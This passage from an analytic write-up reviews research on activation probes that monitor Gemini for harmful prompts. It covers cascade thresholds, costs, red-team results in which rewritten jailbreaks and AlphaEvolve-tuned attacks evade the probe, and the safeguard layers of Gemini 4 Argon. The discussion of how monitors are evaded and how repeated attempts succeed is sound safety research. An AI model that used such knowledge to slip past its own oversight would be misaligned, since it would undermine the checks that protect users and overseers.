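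The researchers found the best thresholds by starting with a system that sends every case to the language model. They then moved cases to the probe, working inward from both ends of its score range and choosing at each step the end that added the least error per language model call avoided. The error can fall at first, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. It rises later, as the probe takes over the less certain cases near the middle of its range.

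Deferring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the best result, with a lower weighted error than Flash alone. Deferring a random 8% would have given an expected error of 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%, barely below the probe's 2.64%. The gain therefore depends on the probe's mistakes being concentrated among cases with intermediate scores. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every cost level, even though the cost estimate ignored the extra text Pro generates while reasoning.

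The cascade saves a lot, but the exact amount is unclear. If every prompt cost the same to process, deferring 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. According to the paper's introduction, a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, and according to an appendix, the best thresholds defer only about 3% of queries. The lower cost may describe a cheaper setting that just beats Flash, but the paper doesn't explain the difference between 8% and 3%. The share of prompts deferred can also be very different from the share of the cost when some prompts are a thousand times as long as others.

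The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The error bars overlap for most settings, and the researchers plotted the curves by trying different thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only the threshold, but it still makes the best point on the curve look slightly better than it would on new data.

Like Anthropic's, this cascade can't catch harmful prompts that the probe passes with high confidence, which matters most when an attacker is trying to lower the probe's score.

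### Rewritten attacks get past the probe

In the red-teaming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each of the short attacks. The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 rewritten attacks (42.5%), while Flash missed 20.7%. On published jailbreaks, the probe missed only 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%, so testing on those alone would have made the probe look considerably safer than it is.

Rewriting a harmful request can make it harmless, and letting it through would then be correct. To exclude such cases, Kramár and colleagues had another model compare Gemini's answer to the rewritten request with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. They counted an attack only if the first answer was at least as harmful as the second.

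Other probes missed fewer of the rewritten attacks than the selected probe. The rolling probe with MultiMax missed 23.0%, close to Flash's rate, and the linear probe that uses the highest running average missed 14.2%. But the MultiMax probe flagged almost twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe, and the linear probe flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. No probe in the study did well on every test.

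Although the paper calls these attacks adaptive, the attacking model had only one attempt at each request and no feedback. In a separate experiment, the researchers told it after each attempt whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. Ten attempts with this feedback were no more successful than ten independent first attempts. That could mean the feedback wasn't very useful, or that this attacking model wasn't good at using it.

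Attackers can benefit from repeated attempts even without feedback. After AlphaEvolve had improved the attacking model's instructions, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time. If every request were equally easy to disguise, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others, but a detector that checks each prompt separately still gives a persistent attacker many chances. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They see the probes as a supplement to other measures, including action against individual users.

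### Probes in Gemini 4 Argon

The paper reports that its findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini products, and thanks a "Gemini Introspection" team for adding them. Probes were still part of Google's defences when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a detailed summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards that operate while the model is in use. These are very likely descendants of the probes in the paper. The other safeguards listed include prompted and fine-tuned classifiers, fixed text patterns and monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

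*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach for a general audience. According to an Italian news report that summarises the post, Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model has three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. The first analyses the request and the surrounding conversation. The second uses internal components to detect harmful inputs that look harmless. The third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that becomes dangerous. The second layer sounds like the probes, but the description is too brief to be certain.

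thezvi complains that Google keeps the details of these safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. The January figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has had time to retrain and improve the probes since then, so they may say little about how well the current ones work. The stakes have also risen. Google can no longer rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, is close to the level at which a model could significantly help people carry out high-impact cyberattacks.

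Google also avoids false alarms for some security professionals by removing the model's usual guardrails rather than improving the detector. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave the model without these guardrails to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google extended access to the programme when it released the model generally. Requests from defenders outside the programme still go through the same filters as everyone else's.
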